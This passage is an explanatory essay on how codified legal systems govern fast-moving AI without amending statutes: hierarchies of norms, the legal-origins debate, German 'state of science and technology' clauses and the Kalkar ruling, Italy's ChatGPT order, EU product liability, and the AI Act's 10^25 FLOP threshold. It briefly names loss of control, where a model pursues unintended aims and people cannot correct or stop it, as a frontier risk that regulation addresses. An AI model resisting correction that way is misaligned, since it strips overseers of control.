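# How civil law jurisdictions can govern fast-moving AI without amending statutes each time

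## How codified legal systems make and change rules

In a civil law, or codified, system, the main source of law is written statutes and codes, and court rulings are formally secondary. Civil law has its roots in Roman law, and its best-known modern models are the French civil code of 1804 and the German one of 1900. In common law systems, which England exported to its colonies, past judgments are themselves a source of law. Common law countries also have codes, but the textbook *The Civil Law Tradition* distinguishes the two systems by the role of codes, which is central in civil law countries and modest elsewhere.

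A civil law country that wants new rules on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore tends to turn first to its legislature. Legislatures take months or years to change a statute, while the abilities of AI models can change within weeks. Ministries, regulators and courts in these countries have long had ways to update rules without amending the statute, and governments now rely on these methods for AI.

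The legal systems covered here are those of France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, China and the European Union (EU). Economists who classify countries by the origin of their commercial law usually group Italy, Spain and Brazil with France, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with Germany.

The EU is included here because of how it makes rules, although it is not a state and two of its 27 members, Ireland and Cyprus, have common law systems. Its treaties serve as a constitution. Below them are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, including the common law ones, and directives, which each member must turn into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts both, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must normally agree on the text. At the next level down, the Commission can adopt delegated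 acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law, and implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying it.

### The ranking of legal norms

Each of these systems ranks its written rules. A rule must comply with every rule above it, and a court (or, in China, a higher state body) can set aside a rule that does not.

| Rank | France | Germany | Japan | South Korea | China |
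|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Constitution of 1958 | Basic Law | Constitution | Constitution | Constitution |
| Statute | *loi* | *Gesetz* | act | act | law of the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee |
| Government decree | *décret* | ordinance of the federal government | cabinet order | presidential decree | administrative regulation of the State Council |
| Ministerial rule | *arrêté* | ordinance of a ministry | ministerial ordinance | ministerial ordinance | departmental regulation |
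| Circular | *circulaire* | administrative provision | circular notice | directive | normative document |
| Guideline | guideline | guideline | guideline | guideline | guideline |

Decrees and ministerial rules bind firms and citizens as statutes do if they stay within the powers granted by the constitution or a statute. Constitutions also limit how much rule-making power a legislature may delegate. A circular is a ministry's instruction to its own officials on how to apply the law, and it usually binds only them. In a guideline, a regulator explains to the public how it interprets the law or what it considers good conduct. A firm does not break the law merely by ignoring a guideline.

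Fewer people have to agree to change a lower-ranking rule. A government bill commonly goes through ministry drafting, consultation, legal review, a cabinet decision, committee work and votes in one or two chambers. A decree skips parliament, and a ministerial rule often skips the cabinet as well. Both still take time. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a draft cabinet order or ministerial ordinance. Some constitutions also let a government issue urgent decrees with the force of a statute. In Italy these lapse after 60 days unless parliament converts them into law, and Brazil allows 60 days with one extension.

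Scholars disagree about how to classify China's legal system. China Justice Observer's *Does China Have Common Law?* (2020) describes the mainland as having "mainly a civil law system", in which court cases are not law, and names Soviet, German and Japanese law as the main influences. Partlett and Ip's *Is Socialist Law Really Dead?* (2016) disputes the assumption that formerly socialist systems were simply returning to civil law. It traces three features of Chinese public law to Soviet models: a constitution built around state power, punishment by administrative bodies, and centralised supervision through the procuracy (the prosecution service) and the courts. Lenin, whose ideas shaped that tradition, regarded law as a political tool. The article *Comparative law and socialist legal systems* also groups China with Vietnam, Laos, North Korea, Cuba and Ethiopia.

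Both descriptions seem right about different parts of the system. China's hierarchy of written norms resembles those of Japan and South Korea, so its experience is a fair guide to how quickly ministries can write and revise rules. It is a poorer guide to whether such rules would last in a country where an opposition party or an independent constitutional court can contest them.

### Frontier AI and the timing problem

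Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose misuse or malfunction could cause large-scale harm. Four risks matter most here. A model could help an attacker find and exploit software flaws on a scale that defenders cannot match. It could give someone the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Its developer could lose control of it, so that it pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot correct or stop it. A thief could also copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and run it without the developer's safeguards.

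The phrase "at a given time" makes a statute difficult to draft, because the models the phrase covers this year may be ordinary two years later. Another difficulty is that much product law starts to apply at the point of sale, whereas theft of weights and loss of control can both happen on the developer's premises before any product reaches a customer.

The EU's AI Act shows how long ordinary legislation can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the proposal classified AI by the risk of its uses, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. ChatGPT was released while those negotiations were under way, in November 2022. The chapter began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could fine providers of such models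 only from August 2026. The rest of the act should take full effect in August 2028, after an amendment in 2026 postponed parts of it. That would be more than seven years after the proposal, though much of the delay comes from transition periods that the legislators chose.

Pressure to legislate on AI has grown in South Korea. Between the opening of the current National Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, about 29 months, its members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI. The previous assembly received 170 in its four-year term, so the monthly rate has risen about 4.7-fold. 김 (2026) reported these figures from the National AI Strategy Committee, the government's coordinating body for AI policy, in the ZDNet Korea article *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The count is a better measure of parliamentary interest than of law made, since a bill may mention AI only in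 passing and may never reach a vote.

The committee responded on 6 November 2026 by adopting a framework for AI legislation across all ministries. If the AI Basic Act (the country's general AI statute) or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or adjust its subordinate rules before proposing a new act. For businesses, the framework prioritizes clarifying existing standards over imposing new duties.

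The framework also allows new statutes in three situations. Defence and national security need their own law because the AI Basic Act excludes them. AI data centres may get their own law if industrial competitiveness requires speed. And if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle, the government will seek rapid legislation. A serious frontier risk would probably fall under this last exception, so the preference for subordinate rules is weakest for the most serious risks. The framework guides ministries, and 김 describes no sanction for a ministry that departs from it, though the committee plans to check how ministries apply it.

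*Regulating for the future*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a general "set and forget" pattern behind such cases, in which governments design rules and then fail to monitor or update them. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people accept rules on a technology most easily while it is new and its effects are hard to know, but resist them once the effects are clear.

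### Does civil law adapt more slowly than common law?

If codified systems were slower by nature, the remedy might be to give judges more power and focus less on decrees and standards. The best-known argument that they are slower comes from economics. In *Law and Finance*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2002) asked why countries with English legal roots tended to have larger financial markets than countries with French ones. According to their "adaptability" argument, judges who can make law respond to new circumstances case by case, and litigants keep challenging inefficient rules until better ones replace them. Where judges can't make law, change has to wait for the legislature, which is slow and costly, and a gap opens between what business needs and what the law supports.

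The argument is against the doctrine of the French Revolution and Napoleon that judges merely apply a complete and clear code, not against civil law in general. French judges soon worked around this doctrine and built most of the law of accidental injury on a single article of the code. On this account, France's colonies received the doctrine without the workaround. Germany rejected it from the start and left room for judges, so the theory treats German-style systems as adaptable. It therefore predicts no special rigidity in Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or France.

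To test this, Beck and colleagues used up to 115 countries (43 with British legal origins, 61 French, six German and five Scandinavian), though gaps in the data cut some regressions to 54. They measured adaptability in two ways: whether judicial decisions count as a source of law, and how strictly judgments must rest on statute as opposed to general fairness. They measured financial development by private credit and stock market value, each as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and by an index of property rights. Because wealthy countries might develop flexible law as a result of their wealth, they estimated the effect in two stages:

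adaptability = δ × (legal origin) + γX + v

financial development = α × (adaptability as predicted by the first stage) + βX + u

X stands for control variables such as latitude, and v and u are error terms. Most countries received their legal tradition through conquest or imitation long ago, so today's financial markets cannot have caused it. The main coefficient, α, measures the effect of the part of adaptability that legal origin explains.

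That effect had the expected sign and was statistically significant in 10 of 12 regressions that also controlled for judicial independence, which never showed the predicted effect. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2004) ranked the two explanations similarly in *Law and Firms' Access to Finance*, using surveys of firms.

The estimates are large enough to doubt. The smallest implies that private credit is 130 percentage points of GDP higher where court decisions are a source of law. Private credit across the whole sample ranges from under 5% of GDP to a little over 140%, and three of the four countries that Beck and colleagues name at the top (the Netherlands, Japan and Switzerland) have civil law systems. An effect nearly as large as that range probably reflects other differences between countries. Engert and Smith (2009) make a more basic objection in *Unpacking Adaptability* that researchers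 cannot observe adaptability directly and that legal origin is an implausible proxy for it.

In *How Do Legal Rules Evolve?*, Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2009) scored the protection of shareholders, creditors and workers in Britain, France, Germany, the United States and India for each year from 1970 to 2005. They found no significant difference between the civil law and common law countries in how legal change occurred. Shareholder protection rose substantially in France and Germany. Worker protection fitted the legal origins theory somewhat better, but varied widely within each legal family. They also point out that courts are only a small part of a legal system's adaptability. Of the 35 criteria listed by Mathias Siems, a member of the team, seven concern judicial decisions, and the rest include quick lawmaking, review of existing law and openness to foreign ideas. The study covers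 only five countries and three fields of business law, and does not cover safety regulation.

Lamoreaux and Rosenthal (2004), in *Legal Regime and Business's Organizational Choice*, also found no evidence that American law evolved more readily when they compared the history of the legal forms open to businesses in France and the United States. Major changes needed new statutes in both countries. Arrunada and Andonova (2008), in *Pro-Market Adaptations*, write that developed economies have for decades based their market law on statutes.

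Politics may explain more than legal family does. Cioffi and Smith (2009), in *Legal Regimes and Political Particularism*, suspect that any real link between legal origin and economic outcomes mainly reflects politics. A theoretical study on VoxEU, where economists summarise their research, similarly finds that statutes can outperform case law where voters hold politicians to account and broadly share preferences, while case law does better where political institutions are weak.

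The claim that civil law is inherently slower looks weak, at least for the rich countries in question, and weaker still for frontier AI. The argument that common law adapts faster depends on judges having a steady stream of disputes through which to correct a rule. Harms such as a stolen model or an engineered pathogen don't produce regular disputes, and the first case might come after the catastrophe. A common law country that wants to prevent these harms also needs a legislature or an agency to act in advance.

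### Five tests for flexible rules

The devices that change rules without a new statute differ a great deal in what they sacrifice, and five tests help to compare them.

Speed here means the time from when a regulator learns of a new danger to when a changed rule applies to firms, including consultation and transition periods. An executive that can make rules quickly can also remove them quickly. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of five AI regimes, recounts that President Biden's 2023 order on AI included a binding duty to report the computing power used to train large models, and that the next administration revoked the order on its first day.

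Whether a rule is binding depends on what happens to a firm that refuses to follow it. The OECD notes that the social network X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. A non-binding rule can also mislead people into believing that the law protects them when it does not.

A rule reaches the developer if it binds the company that trains the model, not only the local firm that builds a product on it. For most of the countries at issue, that company is abroad. Reach also depends on when the duty begins, since one that starts at release comes too late to prevent the theft of weights during development.

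A rule's legitimacy depends on whether an elected body made the basic decision, whether people outside the industry had a say in the drafting, and whether a court can review the result.

Technical competence is the ability of the people who write and apply a rule to understand the models and notice when the rule is out of date. AI companies hold most of that knowledge. Letting them help write the rules narrows the knowledge gap, but the OECD finds that industry-led and jointly led schemes have sometimes protected the public poorly, partly because they put innovation ahead of other aims.

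## Broad legal terms that courts and regulators can reinterpret

A statute can keep the same words for a century while judges and officials change what it requires, if the words are broad enough and someone brings a dispute or an application that raises a new question. The standard example is a sentence in the French civil code of 1804 that judges came to apply to cars.

### The French code and the motor car

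The first sentence of article 1384 (now article 1242) of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. mafr.fr's short commentary *Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur* explains that the drafters meant it only to introduce the special cases that follow, such as buildings in ruins. In any other accident the victim had to prove fault, which became harder as machines spread.

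Delebecque's *La responsabilité du fait des choses* traces how the courts then reinterpreted the sentence. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, applied it to a boiler that had exploded and killed a mechanic. Parliament moved work accidents into a separate law two years later, but courts could still use the new reading for other accidents. On 13 February 1930, in the Jand'heur case, the court applied it to a lorry that had injured a girl. The victim no longer had to prove fault, and the lorry's keeper could escape liability only by proving an outside cause.

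The court kept adjusting the rule. In the 1941 Franck case, a thief had killed a postman with a stolen car. The judges defined the keeper as whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, so the owner was not liable. In 1982 they held that a victim's own carelessness no longer excused the keeper at all. Parliament then intervened with the road accident statute of 5 July 1985, 55 years after Jand'heur. For things other than vehicles, the courts went back to taking the victim's fault into account.

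French judges created a workable law of machine accidents without any change to the code, but it took 34 years to get from the boiler case to the lorry case. The Franck definition would also be awkward to apply to AI. If someone stole a model's weights, the thief would have use, direction and control, and the developer might no longer count as keeper. A victim could still try to prove that the developer's poor security was a fault. Some French scholars distinguish keeping a thing's structure from keeping its behaviour, which could leave a maker answerable for internal defects. It is unsettled whether software is a "thing" in this sense.

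### The German ladder of technical terms

German legislators more often build in flexibility from the start by using deliberately broad terms, whose meaning changes with knowledge while the text stays the same. German technical law has three main ones, listed in this table from least to most strict.

| Term | What the firm must match | How authorities and courts find the content | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
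| Generally accepted rules of technology | Techniques that most practitioners accept and use | They look for the majority view among practitioners | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | The most advanced proven solutions, even if few firms use them | They weigh expert evidence on what is possible | Facts are harder to establish |
| State of science and technology | Precautions that the latest research considers necessary | The licensing authority assesses the research, usually with scientific advisers | May demand what nobody can yet build |

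Switzerland and the EU use similar phrases. A legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, sorts these phrases into the same three types and adds that a technique counts as state of the art only if firms can use it on economically acceptable terms.

Formally, the authority that applies the statute decides what the term means, and a court reviews the result. Ernst Benda, then president of Germany's Constitutional Court, said that in practice expert committees' rulebooks largely determine the state of the art and sometimes freeze it. He made the point in a lecture that opens the collection *Technische Risiken und Recht* by Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981). He also thought judges were often out of their depth with the technical material, even when they posed as "pseudo-experts". German courts later deferred more to the executive. IPPNW's *Biblis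 Klagebegründung*, a claimants' brief against the Biblis nuclear plant, cites a 1985 Federal Administrative Court ruling that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. The licensing authority therefore mostly decides questions of nuclear safety.

### The Kalkar decision

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court considered how much a legislature may leave open in a statute. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit and lost in the first court. The appeal judges thought that, given the dangers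 of plutonium, parliament should have written more concrete criteria for breeders into the act, and they referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

The Constitutional Court upheld the act. Parliament had to make the essential decision itself, and it had done so by allowing nuclear power, including breeder reactors. It could leave the safety standard open because a rigid one, if it could be written at all, would hold back both technical progress and the protection of the public, which the judges called "regression at the expense of safety". Under a term tied to current science, the operator's duty grows as scientific knowledge does. The judges conceded that such a term reduces legal certainty somewhat and leaves authorities and courts to make up what they called a regulatory deficit.

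The judges also had to deal with residual risk, the danger that remains after every required precaution. The act did not demand absolute certainty that no damage would ever occur. It did require the chance of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the consequences would be. Benda connects this with the usual definition:

risk = probability of the accident × extent of the damage

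Suppose an authority tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills ten people, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths at that level, an accident that kills 100,000 could have a yearly chance of only 1 in 100 million. The court set no such numbers. Under its test, an authority may grant a licence only if the state of science and technology "practically" rules out damage, and the public must bear any uncertainty beyond the threshold of "practical reason". Benda admits that this formula draws no firm line, because deciding what is reasonable to tolerate involves a value judgement. He also finds the decision unclear on whether cost may count.

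Under this standard, the authority must refuse a licence if a precaution is necessary according to the latest research but engineers cannot yet build it. The lawyer Rudolf Lukes, whom Benda cites, complained that this reduces "science and technology" to science alone. Since researchers can always imagine a safer plant, the demands might then have no limit.

The constitution may still oblige the legislature to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments call the basis for it into question, and the legislature must act if the dangers become probable. The court did not think that point had come. Kalkar was a prototype, and a decision on industrial use of breeders would not be due before the 1990s. The court left political bodies to judge when danger had become probable, on the ground that courts have no legal criteria for doing so. This makes the duty hard to enforce. Benda mentions an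 early 1981 case about aircraft noise in which the court accepted that a citizen might complain directly about a legislature's failure to act, but the complainants lost.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dates from 2016 and contains no rules on chatbots. But it applies to personal data however a company processes it, and it uses broad terms such as a company's "legitimate interests", so a regulator was able to act against a new product without waiting for a new law.

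On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in Italian media.

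A Rome court suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, after which the decision disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites two legal scholars who read the full reasons, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, as saying that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach. By the time of the fine, Ireland's authority had become its lead regulator, according to the case summary *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. This followed from the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, under which a company with a main EU base answers chiefly to the authority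 there.

The Garante's order took ten days, far less than any legislature needs, and it changed what OpenAI did. But three years after the breach, no Italian court had settled whether the Garante was right about training data. The Garante was also limited to the interest that the GDPR protects, so it could ask about personal data and the age of users but not about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

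### Product liability for software

The French parliament passed the rules in the EU's 1985 directive on defective products in 1998, ten years late. The EU has since replaced that directive with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive covers products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the old rules, and lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a product under them.

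The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is not obvious whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights.

The manufacturer is liable without fault if the product was defective and the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts will have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect of an AI model, and they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Because victims can rarely see inside such a system, a court may order the company to disclose evidence. It may also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult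 and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 version of this defence as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, rather than the usual practice in the industry, so the standard resembles the strictest German term. A rival laboratory's unpublished discovery would probably not count. Under the 1985 directive, the relevant moment was when the product entered circulation. The new directive extends the period for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has to keep up with research after release. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

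Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of data that they don't use professionally. If an attacker used a defective model to shut down a hospital, injured patients might have a claim, but the hospital would not.

### A Kalkar clause for a frontier model

The EU's AI Act already applies an open-ended term, "state of the art", to frontier AI. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models, must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but they do not need a licence to release them. A stricter clause on the Kalkar pattern might allow a company to train and operate a model above a certain capability only if it takes every precaution that existing science and technology show to be necessary to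 prevent damage.

Suppose a company applies for such a licence, and its early tests suggest that the model could give useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The authority would first determine which safeguards are necessary in light of the latest research. Safeguards against theft of the weights would be fairly concrete, because banks and armed forces have long experience with isolated networks and strict limits on staff access. Research on biological misuse is younger, but officials could compare methods such as removing dangerous material from the training data and monitoring users. If a researcher then published a simple way around one of these safeguards, the developer's duty would change without any amendment to the statute. German nuclear law also lets the authority add conditions to a licence it has already granted, and an AI statute would need to grant the same power.

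The clause would give officials the least guidance on loss of control. Researchers disagree about how likely it is and which tests would reveal it, so officials could not simply look up the necessary precautions in the literature. If they concluded that a dependable method of control was necessary and did not yet exist, the severe part of Kalkar would oblige them to refuse. If they decided instead that the danger lay beyond the threshold of practical reason, they would have to treat it as residual risk and let the company proceed. Two careful officials could reach opposite results on the same evidence. The product rule would not settle the matter either, because nobody can currently show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 million rather than 1 in 1,000.

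The authority would also know less than its nuclear counterpart. Germany had a large public reactor research centre at Karlsruhe and standing commissions on reactor safety and radiation. In frontier AI, the companies hold the unreleased models, training records and many test results, and they do not publish all their research. In practice, "existing science" would mean what the applicant chose to show, unless the statute gave officials access to models before release and money to hire people who can test them. Benda wanted expert committees to be balanced by scientific competence, not composed like a parliament, and to leave room for minority opinions. That advice is harder to follow when many leading experts work for the applicant or its competitors.

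The Kalkar decision leaves legislatures less room for delay with AI than with reactors. The court let parliament wait because the reactor was a prototype, years away from industrial use. Companies put new AI models into wide use within months of training them, so a legislature that relied on an open clause would have to re-examine its decision much sooner. It would also still have to pass one statute to create the clause, because the court accepted the open term only after parliament itself had decided to permit the technology.

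### Where reinterpretation stops

Courts decide liability cases after harm has occurred. The French rule helped accident victims because there were many of them and each keeper could usually pay or insure. A company liable for a pandemic would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, so the prospect of damages gives it too weak a reason to prevent one. Licensing authorities and regulators such as the Garante can act earlier, so open terms are more useful when they apply them than when civil judges do.

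Criminal law leaves much less room for reinterpretation. Germany's constitution allows punishment only where a statute defined the offence beforehand, and courts may not extend an offence by analogy. In 1899 the country's highest court held that tapping electricity was not theft because electricity was not a "thing", and the legislature had to create a new offence the next year. Japan's highest court held in 1903 that electricity could be stolen, so the line between interpretation and analogy varies by country.

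Copying a model's weights raises a similar problem, since the owner still has them. German prosecutors would have to rely on the offences of spying on and altering data, which date from 1986, or on trade secrets law. A developer who carelessly trained a dangerous model might have committed no crime if nobody had yet been harmed. In Germany the ban on analogy also covers administrative fines. An authority that fined a company for ignoring "the state of science and technology" would therefore have a weaker legal position than one that refused it a licence.

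Firms can't easily predict what a broad term will require of them. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985 at a cost of about 7 billion marks. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had turned against breeder reactors, withheld the operating permit, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. Opponents of nuclear power may think the clause worked well, but a company deciding whether to invest has to consider that the same words can support a permit under one government and a refusal under the next.

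### Is broad drafting enough on its own?

A technology-neutral rule describes a harm or a function rather than a particular technique. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel 2026) argues, mainly from the history of the AI Act, that legislatures that draft this way still need special procedures for updating the law. Some hold that interpretation is enough to keep such rules current and that extra procedures only add complexity.

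The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released during the negotiations, did not fit this scheme because the same model can help with a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software. Even a generous reading of the categories could not cover it, so legislators had to add a chapter that covers such models whatever their use. Schrepel points out that they could do this only because the act had not yet passed. He concludes that broad language works for unexpected developments only when the framework's underlying assumptions are sound.

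The episode seems a good argument against classifying AI by purpose, but a weaker one against broad terms. The 2021 draft tied its duties to particular purposes, which is a fairly specific way to write a law. The GDPR has no list of purposes that can become outdated, and the Garante could apply it to ChatGPT about four months after the product appeared. A duty to take every necessary precaution would also have covered general-purpose models, though with the uncertainty described above about what it required.

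Schrepel (2025), *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, is more persuasive on the division of labour. It proposes keeping liability and fundamental rights in the statute and letting ministries or the Commission revise technical matters such as size thresholds and methods of risk assessment. A court can decide, after hearing arguments, whether a developer was careful enough, but it can't sensibly derive from the word "careful" the amount of computing power above which a company must report a training run.

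His proposal undervalues the fact that courts and regulators can reinterpret broad terms without waiting for the Commission to start a revision. He complains that only the Commission can start one in any of the eight EU digital laws he examined, and that six of them contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. But a farmer was able to ask the country's highest judges to interpret the Atomic Energy Act, and one national authority was able to test the GDPR against a new chatbot while the other regulators were still considering it. The Rome judgment weakens the regulators' route, because a foreign developer with a base in one member state can now argue that only the authority there may finally decide the case.

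## Delegated regulation, and the compute thresholds for AI models

Legislatures usually let the executive set and revise the numbers in a technical law. They do so through delegated regulation, meaning binding rules that a government, ministry or agency makes under a power in a statute. For frontier AI, the main example is the compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, roughly single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. The EU and South Korea both have such thresholds, and the executive in each can change the figure without a new statute.

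### From enabling clause to binding rule

A delegated rule starts with an enabling clause in the statute, which sets who may make the rule and on what subject. For the EU threshold, that clause is Article 51(3) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, this power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke it at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain in force.

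Commission staff then write a draft. For general-purpose models, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, does the drafting. Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* sets out, and it usually also gives the public four weeks to comment.

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and it ends early if both say they have no objection. Either can block the act but not amend it. Vetoes are rare, but in July 2019 the Council vetoed an act on communication between cars that critics thought favoured Wi-Fi over mobile networks.

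Once published, the act binds firms directly. Member states and EU institutions then have two months to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. A firm can seek annulment only if the act concerns it directly, but it can also dispute the act's validity later, when contesting a decision based on the act. The judges examine whether the Commission stayed within the enabling clause and whether only the legislature could decide the question.

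National procedures differ mainly in who checks the executive. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must approve many federal ordinances. In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, advises the government on important draft decrees and can later annul them. South Korea's National Assembly receives presidential decrees only after the government has made them, and it can object that a decree departs from the statute.

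Implementing acts are the other kind of EU delegated regulation. The Commission submits a draft to a committee of member state officials, who vote on it, and the Parliament has no veto. An implementing act can't change the law's text, so the Commission could not use one to move the threshold. One implementing act governs the AI Act's scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. It requires at least a simple majority of the panel for a formal warning about a model (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Another concerns the AI Office's procedures in enforcement cases. It was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

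### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

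A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, the duty can apply before training has finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.

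The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. The act's criteria, set out in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), start with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used. Later criteria include benchmark performance and number of users. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and lets the Commission update the criteria by delegated act.

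Designation is a decision about one model, so the three-month wait for Parliament and Council does not apply. That probably makes it the EU's quickest legal way to bring a small but dangerous model under the extra duties. Its weak point is information. Providers must also report models that have high-impact capabilities but fall below the compute threshold, yet no presumption applies to these models, so each provider is the first to judge its own. The panel that is supposed to notice such cases is new and held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026.

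Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the act is more a stand-in for uncertainty about these models than a concrete threshold. The open list of criteria supports that reading. Still, a company planning a training run can calculate its compute in advance and check it against the threshold, whereas the Kalkar formula gave reactor builders no such number.

### A calendar for one change

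Suppose the Commission decides on 1 February 2027 to change the threshold. The AI Act sets only the length of the objection period, so the other durations here are estimates.

| Step | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation of national experts | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Public comment | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Revision, internal approval and translation | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
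| Objection period | 1 month (both institutions waive it early) | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| New figure applies | 1 July 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |

The largest training runs have grown roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 3.2 (4^(10/12)) during the ten months a delegated act typically takes, and by a factor of about seven if the process is slow. A compute threshold that matched the largest runs when officials began drafting would be well below them when it took effect. The AI Act also has no emergency procedure for delegated acts. Some other EU laws, including the one on food controls, let an urgent delegated act apply immediately while the Parliament and the Council review it.

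Ordinary legislation was recently no slower than delegation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026), and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. They had an unusual incentive to hurry, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI would otherwise have begun to apply in August. The original AI Act took more than three years. Delegation also keeps the subject narrow, whereas a bill to change one number gives every government and party a chance to reopen the rest of the law.

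### Has the Commission used its power?

No change to the compute threshold had taken effect by 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend it.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's report for the news service MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to handle the update separately from its broader simplification of digital law.

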